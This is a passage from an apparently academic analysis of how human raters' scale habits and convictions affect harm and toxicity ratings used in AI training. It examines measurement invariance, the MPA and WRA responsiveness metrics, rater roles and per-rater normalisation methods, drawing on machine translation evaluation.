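Survey researchers have often found that response styles differ between countries. *Clusters of cultures* cites a study in which respondents in Spain, Italy and Greece were more acquiescent than those in Germany, France and England. Acquiescence is also more common among older people and people with less education. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* gives the example of Americans, who tend to choose the ends of many scales more often than Japanese respondents do.

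The usual explanations for these differences are weak. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that researchers have linked collectivism, a cultural emphasis on the group over the individual, to acquiescent, extreme and especially middle responding. A theory that covers both middle and extreme answers predicts little about any particular group. The findings also conflict. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* describes a study by Lamm and Keller that found more extreme responding in collectivist settings, while the comparison of Americans and Japanese found the opposite. Individuals also vary within every country. *Student assessment of teaching as a source of information* reports research in which acquiescence, extremity, midpoint responding and socially desirable answers formed one general factor, closely related to personality. A developer therefore cannot infer a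 rater's habits from nationality.

Scale habits can still change the conclusion of a large study. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, re-analysed a survey of love in 45 countries. The original analysis had found that reported love rises with economic development up to a point and then falls. Ulitzsch and colleagues fitted one model that assumed everybody used the nine-point scale alike and another that let countries differ in extreme responding. The coefficient for the curve was −0.06 (95% interval −0.10 to −0.02) in the first model and −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01) in the second. The second interval includes zero, so the curve may be an artefact of scale use, but the intervals overlap heavily and the re-analysis does not show that the curve is absent. They add that nobody can tell which of the many available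 adjustments is best for a given dataset, and they recommend trying several.

### The identification problem

Suppose that raters in group G score every item 20 points higher than raters in group H, on a scale where high scores mean harm. Each score is the sum of two unknown quantities:

recorded score = harm the rater sees + the rater's habit with the scale

The 20 points may come from habit, from the harm that G sees, or from both, and each explanation fits the scores equally well. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because it only measures the total more precisely. But the explanation matters when a developer decides whether to adjust the scores. Subtracting 20 points makes the groups comparable if G merely prefers high numbers, but it removes G's disagreement from the data if G sees more harm.

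Rank-based statistics do not solve this. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used two of them to compare demographic groups' harm ratings of AI-generated images. The Mann-Whitney test detects whether one group tends to give higher scores, so it would detect the gap between G and H but not its cause. Kendall's tau measures how closely two groups agree on the order of items, so the gap would not affect it, whatever the cause.

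Real differences between groups are seldom the same for every item, which can help distinguish them from scale habits. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) describes a 2022 study of toxic language by Sap and colleagues, in which more conservative raters gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity scores than other raters did, but gave posts in African American English higher ones. A habit of scoring everything high or low cannot produce differences in opposite directions.

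Maurer and colleagues looked for more such patterns in existing datasets of harmful language, using a statistical model that gave every rater and every item its own baseline. No rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, or in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues suspect that the rater baselines explain the difference. POPQUORN's 262 raters gave about 50 ratings each, and a model without rater baselines treats one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 different people. Maurer and colleagues' method pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, so small average differences may still exist.

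Some effects depended on characteristics of both the rater and the text. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters'. A constant habit of scoring high or low would not fully explain this, but the two groups need not differ in their values. Younger raters may recognise joking uses of a word that older raters take literally.

### Evidence from outside the scores

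Items with an agreed answer can help separate scale habits from real differences of conviction. If G gives 20 points to a question about the weather in Seattle, habit is the natural explanation. If both groups give it 0, a constant habit is less likely, although the end of the scale can hide one. But most items that people agree on are near the ends of the scale. A rater who uses the ends like everyone else may still have an unusual idea of what 60 means, and cut-offs are usually set around such scores.

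Under the definition used in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a comment is toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that others would probably leave the discussion. A researcher could also check behaviour, by observing whether members of G leave discussions or hide comments more often than members of H who see the same material. If they do not, the extra 20 points look more like a scale habit, although someone who is used to abuse may see the harm and stay.

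Interviewers can ask what a rater meant by a score of 70 and whether the system should block the answer. Interviewing is slow, and some people will come up with their reasons only when asked, but it is still the most direct way to find out whether two groups understood a word differently.

Researchers can also test for measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

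F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the recorded answer, ξ is the underlying quality, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Among people who see the same amount of harm, the chance of each answer must not depend on the group. Researchers usually test this with several questions about the same quality, and model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × underlying quality + error

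The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the quality, and the intercept is the question's baseline. Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong together in every group. Weak (or metric) invariance adds equal loadings. Strong invariance adds equal intercepts, which are needed to compare group averages fairly. Strict invariance adds equal error variances.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, applied these tests to hate speech. Their 170 raters judged one hateful and one neutral post on a list of statements, such as whether the post encourages violence. The tests did not reject weak or strong invariance between younger and older raters (p = 0.36 and 0.82), but they clearly rejected strict invariance (p < 0.001). Sang and Stanton conclude that older raters express different beliefs about violent content and groundless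 accusations. Their result does not support this, because unequal error variances show only that one group's answers are more scattered. The passed tests are also weak evidence of invariance, because only 27 of the raters were older than 33.

Invariance tests also fail to detect the original problem, a habit that shifts every answer equally. Suppose all the questions have equal loadings and G's habit adds 20 points to each answer. A model with equal intercepts and a higher average of perceived harm in G fits these answers perfectly. The test for strong invariance then passes, and the analyst mistakes the habit for conviction. The tests can detect a habit that affects some questions more than others, such as acquiescence when half of the questions are reversed.

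### Do scores rise with the gravity of the harm?

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether a rater's scores go up as content gets worse. They use "severity" for how bad the content is, but "gravity" is clearer because "severity" also means a rater's strictness.

In their model, each item i has a true gravity Vᵢ that nobody can observe. Rater j perceives the gravity as

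Vᵢʲ = fⱼ(Vᵢ)

where fⱼ is the rater's own perception function, which for ordinary raters depends on lived experience. A response function then turns perceived gravity into probabilities for each score. The graver the item seems to the rater, the more likely a high score must be, or at least no less likely. Conviction belongs in the perception function and scale habits belong in the response function. But the data contain only the final score, so the method cannot separate the two.

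Mishra and colleagues call a rater responsive if the rater's scores show ordering and discrimination. Ordering means that an item with a higher score is more likely to exceed any given level of gravity. Discrimination means that items above a given level are more likely to get high scores than items below it. True gravity cannot be observed, so the team instead uses a reference that marks items as safe or unsafe. The reference comes either from trained experts who follow guidelines or from crowd raters outside the group under study.

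Monotonic Precision Area (MPA) measures ordering. Precision(s) is the share of items with score s that the reference marks as unsafe. For each score, the metric adds up how far this share exceeds the highest share found so far among the lower scores:

Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max Precision(j)], summed over i = 0 to s − 1, with the maximum over j = 0 to i

The MPA is the total of Y over all scores, divided by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Negative results count as 0.

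Weighted Recall Area (WRA) measures discrimination:

WRA = Σ P(score < s | safe) × P(score = s | unsafe), summed over all scores s

This is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

In an invented example of how the two metrics behave, three raters score the same 50 items, 23 of which are unsafe according to the reference. The steady rater and the flat rater each use all five scores, from 0 to 4, ten times. The third rater gives 0 to all 27 safe items and 4 to all 23 unsafe ones.

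| Rater | Unsafe items at score 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Flat in the middle | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ends only | 0 | unused | unused | unused | 23 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

For the flat rater, a score of 3 indicates no more danger than a score of 1, and MPA drops more than WRA. The third rater agrees with the reference about every item but has by far the lowest MPA under the team's published code, because MPA is higher when a rater uses the whole scale. A low MPA can therefore reflect a habit of giving extreme scores rather than an unusual perception of harm. Mishra and colleagues list unused scores as one possible cause of a low MPA and advise checking how a group distributes its scores.

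### Results by group and by reference

The team first applied the metrics to the image ratings from *Whose View of Safety?*. Crowd raters had scored AI-generated images, together with their prompts, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The raters belonged to 30 groups of nearly equal size, defined by gender, age and five ethnicities. Five experts had also judged each image safe or unsafe. Mishra and colleagues used the most common score in each group as that group's score.

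Measured against the experts' ratings, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. They distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as others did, but their finer distinctions matched the guidelines less closely. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3.

The Black groups had the lowest MPA and WRA when the rest of the crowd was the reference, although neither their scores nor the images had changed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the experts' guidelines may cover them. The metrics do not test this explanation, but another result in the paper fits it. Black raters agreed significantly more with one another (0.257) than with other raters (0.230), while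 Latinx raters agreed about equally with one another (0.245) and with others (0.247). Black raters therefore seem to share something that others lack, although a shared way of using the scale could produce the same pattern.

The results by type of violation are more informative about scale habits. Measured against the experts, Latinx raters had the lowest MPA on sexual images (0.34, versus 0.45 for white raters). On violent images they had the second highest of the five ethnic groups, and on images with biased content they and Black raters were the most responsive. A general scale habit should have lowered their results on all three types. Their low result on sexual images more probably reflects a different view of such images or a different reading of the task.

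The second dataset contains about 107,000 online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. It has no expert judgements, so the team used only the crowd reference. Groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, as did LGBTQ groups. Groups aged 18 to 24 did best on the two metrics combined, perhaps because they know the slang of the source websites. If so, the difference reflects knowledge of the material more than a scale habit or a moral conviction.

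Mishra and colleagues warn developers not to use the metrics to exclude groups with low responsiveness. They recommend selecting the most responsive raters within each group when the goal is to follow expert guidelines. This keeps every group in the sample but favours members whose perceptions match the guidelines. If a developer instead selected raters by their responsiveness to the crowd reference, the selected Black raters would be those who agreed most with everybody else, and the sample might lose the perspective that made the group worth consulting.

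### Judging content about one's own group

Comparing a rater's ratings with each other can remove a constant habit. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which about 10,000 raters answered ten questions about social media comments. This statistical model estimates each comment's hatefulness and each rater's severity together. High severity here means that a rater gives fewer hate ratings, the opposite of what it means on a harm scale.

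The team estimated each rater's severity once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people. The rater's lean is the second estimate minus the first, and a positive lean means the rater more readily sees hate in comments about Black people. A habit of giving high scores to everything affects both estimates and cancels out.

Across 4,276 raters, the median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. The typical Black rater's odds of choosing the next higher hate category were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people. For the typical white rater, the figure was 0.97. The paper says in one sentence that raters are "more lenient" towards comments about their own group, but its figures show the opposite.

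Leans varied widely within both groups and also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation. For most individual raters, the lean was not statistically significant, so a group average is not a good reason to adjust a particular Black or white rater's scores. In another model that covered eight racial identities, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group, but Latinx raters were not, despite a large sample.

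One comment in the corpus insulted a Black woman in racial terms. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, but the groups agreed about how violent it was. A halo effect or general severity would probably have raised Black raters' violence ratings too. This is only one comment, and two of the four differences were significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

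In an experiment at Google, Goyal and colleagues asked separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and control raters who belonged to neither group to judge the same 25,500 comments. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. Compared with the African American pool, the control raters were less likely to see threats (odds ratio 0.71) but slightly more likely to see insults (1.07). Of the comments on which the pools strongly disagreed, 71% mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about half of those on which they agreed. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly and saw explanations of their mistakes. This may have made the pools more alike, although Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous questions about the two identities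 out of the screening.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) reanalysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It represented the meaning of each comment numerically and tested whether the same meanings predicted the hate scores of white raters and raters of colour. They mostly did. The difference in how meaning predicted the two groups' scores explained 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern and the average gap. White raters seemed to respond more to explicit attacks, and raters of colour more to material that depends on context. But these themes changed when the paper used another numerical representation of the words, so only the existence of a small difference is well supported.

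White raters also gave slightly higher hate scores on average in this analysis, which seems to contradict Sachdeva and colleagues. Both results can be true, because an average over one kind of comment includes raters' general scoring habits, while a lean removes them. The newer analysis also groups all raters of colour together, so an Asian rater judging a comment about Black people is counted as judging a comment about their own group. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki also treat ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the average gap look more certain than it is. Maurer and colleagues, who accounted for this, found no clear average effect of race in the same corpus.

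Sachdeva and colleagues prefer the word "sensitivity" to "bias" because hate speech ratings have no agreed correct answer. They still recommend that, where necessary, developers train majority-group raters to be as sensitive as minority raters, who have relevant experience. They also reject any sensitivity that favours white supremacy. These positions are defensible, but they depend on what a developer wants raters to contribute and do not follow from the ratings.

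### What a developer may correct

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following models, where the researchers tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the evidence role, raters help the developer learn a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or the views of a community. In the authority role, raters have some right to decide because of who they are, as a random and representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect.

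Each role permits different corrections to the 20-point gap between G and H:

| Role of the raters | Scale habit | Conviction the developer does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | May correct | May overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | May correct | May overrule with better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | May correct | Must keep, in proportion to its share of the community |
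| Authority | May correct by a rule fixed in advance | Must respect within the agreed limits |

The identification problem hardly matters in the extension role, because designers who agree with H can remove G's extra 20 points whether these came from habit or conviction. When raters provide evidence about a fact, G may know something that H does not, especially about harms to its own members, so disagreement alone is no reason to correct G. The problem is most serious when a developer wants to know a community's views, because subtracting a gap of unknown origin may misrepresent those views.

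In Mishra and colleagues' study, choosing a reference partly means choosing between these roles. A group that scores low against expert guidelines is extending them poorly, but a group that scores low against the crowd may hold a view that a survey of the community should preserve.

Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI's 2022 instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. G and H may therefore have answered different questions, which is another possible source of the 20-point gap.

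Coyne also argues that a developer cannot consistently treat raters as both an authority and an extension of its designers' judgment. If it selects raters who agree with the designers, or overrules raters who disagree, the raters lose the independence their authority depends on. A company that does this and then says the public decided is shifting responsibility for its own choices.

Few existing groups of raters meet the conditions for authority, and Coyne does not think every task needs it. Companies have a legitimate interest in their products' style, and the extension role makes clear who is responsible for the result. Coyne would use authority for political controversies, evidence about community views for offensiveness, and evidence about facts for accuracy. Separate procedures would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality.

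Where raters do have authority, a developer can reduce the effect of scale habits by changing the question. One of Coyne's examples asks whether the system "should not be able to produce this output". A yes-or-no answer counts as one vote, so a rater who tends to give high ratings has no more influence than anyone else. Acquiescence could still distort the result, and the developer can check for it by instead asking a random half of the raters whether the system should be able to produce the output.

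## Rescaling each rater's scores separately

The simplest corrections for scale habits use only the rater's own scores, replacing each score with its position relative to that person's other scores. An analyst can apply them in a few lines of code after collecting the ratings. These methods assume that, without their scale habits, all raters would have given the same average score, and most also assume that their scores would have had the same spread.

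### Four methods

In the formulas below, x is one of a rater's scores, m is the mean of all that rater's scores, and s is the standard deviation of those scores (the square root of their average squared distance from m). The results use the harm scores for answers W, X, Y and Z from the first section: 10, 20, 30 and 40 from rater A, 50, 60, 70 and 80 from rater B, and 0, 0, 100 and 100 from rater C.

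| Method | Formula | A and B | C | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | x − m | −15, −5, 5, 15 | −50, −50, 50, 50 | −26.7, −20, 20, 26.7 |
| Z-score | (x − m) ÷ s | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1.23, −0.63, 0.63, 1.23 |
| Min-max | (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.22, 0.78, 1 |
| Rank | position from lowest to highest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.17, 1.83, 3.17, 3.83 |

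All four methods give A and B identical rescaled scores, because B's raw scores differ from A's only by a constant. The methods differ in how much influence C has. In the raw scores, C's gap between X and Y is 100 points, ten times A's gap, and centring preserves that ratio. Z-scores shrink C's gap to 2 and A's to 0.89, so C has only a little over twice as much effect on the comparison as A.

The centred means in the last column are the raw means minus 46.7, so the answers keep the same order and the same gaps between them. Centring can change the order or the gaps only if different raters scored different items.

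Centring does change individual verdicts. Suppose the analyst adds the overall mean of 46.7 back to the centred scores, so that the old cut-off of 50 still makes sense. A and B now both have scores of 31.7, 41.7, 51.7 and 61.7, and either of them alone would block Y and Z. A system that counts objections would miss B's objection to X and record two objections from A, who gave nothing more than 40.

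Converting scores to ranks discards more information than the other methods do. *How to standardize (if you must)* (D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci, 2017) gives an example that translates easily to raters. Two raters each score 100 items. The first gives 6 to ten items, 5 to an eleventh and 2 to the rest. The second gives 6 to nine items, 3 to a tenth and 2 to the rest. The second rater's 3 ranks tenth, above the first rater's 5, which ranks eleventh. The z-scores are 0.55 for the 3 and 2.09 for the 5, an order that fits most people's intuition better.

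Z-scores and min-max scores are undefined for a rater who gives every item the same score, because the formula divides by zero. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest between translation systems, removes such raters (Knowles, 2021, *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*). A rater who gives every translation the same score is probably careless, but in a harm study the same rule would remove anyone who sincerely found every item acceptable, or every item intolerable.

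### Equal say

Z-scores can also be defended philosophically, as a way of sharing out influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, developed this defence mainly for a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory gives every option a number for how strong the reasons are to choose it, but the unit is arbitrary, as it is for one person's utilities. Their principle of equal say requires that theories in which the person has equal confidence get equal influence over the decision. They expect the arguments to be relevant to comparisons between people too, so raters can take the place of theories.

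They consider several methods, each of which equalises one statistical property:

- Range normalisation equalises the distance between the highest and lowest values, as min-max scaling does.
- Variance normalisation equalises the average squared distance from the mean. Combined with centring, it gives z-scores.
- MADAM normalisation equalises the mean absolute deviation around the median.
- Mean-difference normalisation equalises the average gap between two options picked at random.

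One rater might score nine options 0 and one option 100, while another scores five options 0 and five 100. The first rater's standard deviation is 30, so the gap between 0 and 100 becomes 100 ÷ 30 = 3.33 standard deviations. The second rater's is 50, so the same gap becomes 2.

| Property equalised | Gap for the rater with one objection | Gap for the rater with five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
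| Variance | 3.33 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Mean difference | 5.56 | 2 | 2.78 |
| MADAM | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Except under range normalisation, an objection counts for more if the rater makes few of them.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two ways to make equal say precise. The first starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on the choice if it gives all options the same value. They therefore measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest set of uniform values. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is

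√[(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] = √n × s

so equalising the distance means equalising the variance. Adding up the absolute differences instead leads to MADAM, and taking only the largest difference leads to range normalisation. The paper's proof omits the factor √n, which is harmless as long as everyone scores the same number of options. With unequal workloads it matters. At equal distance, a rater with 400 items would have half the standard deviation of a rater with 100, whereas z-scores give both the same.

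The second approach is based on voting power, the chance that one more vote decides an election. A tiny increase in confidence in a theory can reverse the order of two options only if they were almost tied, and the chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between the options' values under that theory. Making the average of this chance over all pairs equal for every theory gives mean-difference normalisation. But the value gained from a reversal, according to the theory, also grows with the gap. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives a quantity proportional to the square of the gap, and equalising its average instead gives variance normalisation. The proof assumes, among other things, that no option is favoured in advance and that an option's chance of being available does not depend on which others are.

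Variance is the only method that both arguments support, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best of its kind. They admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

Their main opponents had written about comparisons between people. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that range normalisation (the zero-one rule) is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility represents strength of preference. The economist Amartya Sen had already doubted in 1970 that this rule was especially fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. For example, one could set the value of each person's worst option to 0 and make the values of all their options sum to 1.

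MacAskill and colleagues reply to Hausman by offering other methods that also yield comparisons, and they argue that range normalisation works badly. Suppose someone has 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation treats lying to a murderer at the door as being as bad under the first theory as those ten billion lives are under the second, so the ban on lying outweighs utilitarianism despite the person's 1% confidence in it. Min-max scaling similarly gives more influence to raters who use only the ends of a scale.

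They object that Sen's alternative treats mirror-image views unequally. A rater who gives 100 to one option in ten and 0 to the others would have a gap of 1 after rescaling, while a rater who gives 100 to nine and 0 to one would have a gap of 0.11. This is a good objection, but Sen mentioned the alternative only to show that the zero-one rule was not the only candidate. His doubt still partly applies, because the choice between variance, MADAM and mean difference depends on which notion of distance or voting power seems natural.

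MacAskill and colleagues also distinguish three possible purposes of normalisation: to find out how the values really compare, to limit the influence of extreme views whatever the real comparison is, or to set a convention where there is no fact to discover. They leave open which purpose is right and disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first. An analyst who uses z-scores to remove raters' habits in using the scale is pursuing the first purpose, and an argument about fair influence does little to show that the corrected scores are more accurate.

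### The choice of items and the problem of cycles

Equal say depends on which options an analyst uses to calculate the spread. Suppose a developer adds 90 harmless items to the ten in the last example, and both raters score all of them 0. The gap rises from 3.33 to 10.05 standard deviations for the rater with one objection, and from 2 to 4.59 for the rater with five. The first rater's objection used to count 1.67 times as much as one of the second's, and now counts 2.19 times as much, even though neither rater changed a score and they agreed on every new item.

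MacAskill and colleagues recommend "broad" normalisation, which calculates the spread over every situation the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each one was at the outset. "Narrow" normalisation uses only the options in the current choice. It is easier to apply, but it can recommend the first option over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Their proof needs only three options. Here it is with ten raters in place of degrees of confidence, and with higher scores for better options:

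| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three raters | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three raters | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any narrow method gives every rater the same gap between them, so the option that more raters prefer wins. Q beats P by seven to three, R beats Q by seven to three, and P beats R by six to four, which forms a cycle. Normalising over all three options at once avoids the cycle. All the raters already have the same spread over the three options, and the totals are 9 for P, 10 for Q and 11 for R.

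Narrow normalisation also prevents any choice from mattering more to one person than another, and it gives a batch of trivial items the same spread of scores as a batch of serious ones.

Some rating projects normalise over small sets of scores without describing it that way. WMT has sometimes calculated z-scores for each batch of 100 to 200 sentences instead of for each rater. A rater can then give two translations the same score, but the translations get different z-scores because one was in a better batch. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared raters' raw scores with their batch-wise z-scores. Using a single mean and standard deviation per rater would give a rank correlation of exactly 1. With batch-wise z-scores, the correlation was usually above 0.9 but dropped to 0.76 in the extreme cases.

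### When raters receive different items

Rescaling each rater's scores separately can put items in the wrong order even if every rater scores them correctly. Suppose one rater receives items whose true harm is 10, 20 and 30, another receives items whose true harm is 70, 80 and 90, and both score them correctly. Each rater's z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The item with a harm of 30 therefore gets 1.22 and the item with a harm of 80 gets 0, so a filter using these scores would block the less harmful item first. Centring, min-max scaling and converting each rater's scores to ranks reverse the order of these two items as well.

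Knowles looked for this problem in WMT results from 2018 to 2020, where raters scored translation quality from 0 to 100. Earlier tasks showed isolated sentences, and almost every batch contained translations from every system. When WMT began sampling whole documents to give raters context, a batch could no longer include every system. Some systems then shared batches with strong competitors more often than others did, which lowered their z-scores.

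Knowles recalculated the rankings as if one system had never taken part. A system's average raw score does not depend on which other systems are in the contest, so any change in the order of the remaining systems comes from the normalisation.

| System removed | Order changed, isolated sentences | Order changed, sentences in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 contests | 18 of 25 |
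| Best system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |
| Worst system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems trading places, but others affected the published conclusions. Knowles divided the scores of the human translations in the 2020 English–German contest by various amounts and left all other scores unchanged. Depending on the divisor, one system was significantly worse than a rival, significantly better, or not significantly different.

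Harm ratings can fail in the same way whenever a developer assigns items to raters by topic. If one team reviews weapons requests and another reviews everyday complaints, their average ratings should differ, and converting each rater's scores to z-scores will remove that difference.

### When groups differ in their average

Giving everyone the same items solves that problem, but centring still removes differences between raters' average scores, whether those differences reflect how raters use the scale or what they believe. Suppose members of a group targeted by four hateful posts score the posts' harm at 65, 75, 85 and 95, an average of 80. Other raters score the same posts at 25, 35, 45 and 55, an average of 40. After centring, both groups' scores are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the 40-point difference is gone.

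Rescaling each rater's scores separately need not change the average over all raters, but it can change the outcome of any rule that uses each group's average. Suppose a platform removes a post if either group's average exceeds 70. On the raw scores, it removes three of the four posts. If the analyst subtracts each rater's mean from their scores and adds back the overall mean of 60, both groups' averages for the four posts become 45, 55, 65 and 75, and the platform removes only one.

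Centring can even reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the targeted group scores two ordinary insults at 60 and two attacks on its own members at 100, while everyone else scores all four posts at 40. The centred scores are −20, −20, 20 and 20 for the targeted group and 0 for everyone else. The analyst can still see that the targeted group distinguishes between the two kinds of post, but the group now appears to find the ordinary insults milder than other people do, although it scored them 20 points higher.

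A centred score is comparable only with the same person's other scores. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, liken comparing such scores across people to standardising the body measurements of a mouse and an elephant and concluding that the mouse has the longer tail. Comparing people this way assumes that they all have the same total to distribute, which in a harm study means that they all see the same amount of harm overall.

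Centring also creates patterns that were not in the data. Each person's centred scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one item forces the others down. If the items have equal variances, the average correlation between them becomes −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of items. With four items this is −0.33, whatever people think about them. Fischer and Milfont centred the answers of 150 students to a 50-item personality questionnaire and tried to recover its five known dimensions, but only two matched the original analysis by the usual criterion. An analyst who looks for groups of like-minded raters in centred harm scores could find similar artefacts.

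They advise researchers to include response styles in a statistical model and estimate their effect, because subtracting a response style of unknown size can do more damage than leaving it in.

### Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers have tested separate rescaling more thoroughly than anyone in AI alignment. WMT began standardising each rater's scores separately in 2017, when it also adopted the 0-to-100 scale. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, asked whether standardising scores this way makes rankings of translation systems more replicable.

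The raters were professional translators who marked errors as minor or major. A formula turned these marks into scores, with higher scores for worse translations. The team collected almost 140,000 ratings for English–German and English–Chinese, with three raters per document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and calculated how often a repeat of a study would confirm the direction of every significant difference in the original.

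Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the gain was often modest in well-designed studies, where the same rater judges every system's version of a document and all raters do an equal share of the work. The gain was larger when some raters did far more than others, or when the team assigned translations to raters without regard to document or system. Assigning all versions of a document to one rater helped more than rescaling did, and roughly doubled stability for English–German. The recommendation of z-scores is therefore explicitly weak.

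The team also tried giving more weight to raters who find more errors, on the theory that they are more attentive, but this brought little benefit. The idea still matters for harm ratings, because z-scoring treats a rater who finds more problems as merely harsher instead of more attentive.

Two limits matter for value data. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a method could make rankings more consistent while moving them away from the truth. They also studied only the order of systems, not the absolute quality of each one. A harm cut-off depends on the absolute level, which z-scores remove by design.

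Later practice varies. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) normalised their expert scores as this study recommends. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to make the correction unnecessary. They gave professional translators a scale with five-point steps and a description of each quality level, and showed up to four translations of the same text side by side. With three translations on screen instead of one, the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation dropped from 20.0 to 17.0 points, and the time per passage dropped from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. But raters were no more consistent with themselves (10.5 points against 9.7). The team ranks systems by plain averages, which is reasonable because it shuffled the translations across screens.

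The absolute scores were less stable than the rankings. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when raters saw one translation at a time and 68.7 when they saw two, and every other system also scored higher with two. Zouhar and colleagues wanted to compare systems, so a shift that affects all of them does little harm. But a fixed cut-off of 65 would have rejected the weakest system when raters saw one translation and accepted it when they saw two.

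### How many items each rater needs

Nobody has established a minimum number of items per rater. Translation researchers sometimes cite a figure of 15 ratings from a 2015 study, but that is the number of ratings per item, not per rater.

A rough guide is the standard error of a rater's mean, which is s/√n if the rater's items are a random sample from a common pool. If the standard deviation of the rater's scores, s, is 25 points, the standard error is 7.9 points for n = 10 items and 2.5 for 100. The difference between two raters' means has a standard error of 11.2 points with 10 items each and 3.5 with 100. With ten items, centring could easily add more noise than it removes. Sentences from the same document tend to be similar, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent items.

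One remedy for short records is to apply only part of the correction, as Raj did with the offsets and slopes in *PEBS*. Under the usual assumptions, the best share of a rater's offset to remove is n/(n + s²/t²), where t is the standard deviation of the true offsets between raters. If s is 25 and t is 10, the share is 62% with 10 items and 94% with 100.

Knowles and Lo have the best evidence from real raters. At WMT in 2022, between 8 and 17 raters per language pair scored the same set of about 100 sentences and then went on to other batches. For raters who completed many batches, the overall mean was usually close to their mean on the common set. The means of single batches varied much more, even though each batch had at least 100 sentences. A hundred items can therefore be enough for rescaling, but only if they are comparable across raters.

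Z-scores change the centre and width of a rater's distribution but not its shape, so differences in shape remain however many items each rater scores. In the same data, one rater of English–Japanese translations never gave a score below 52, which a z-score can correct. Another gave only 13 different scores, mostly close to the tick marks on the slider, and a z-score cannot correct that.

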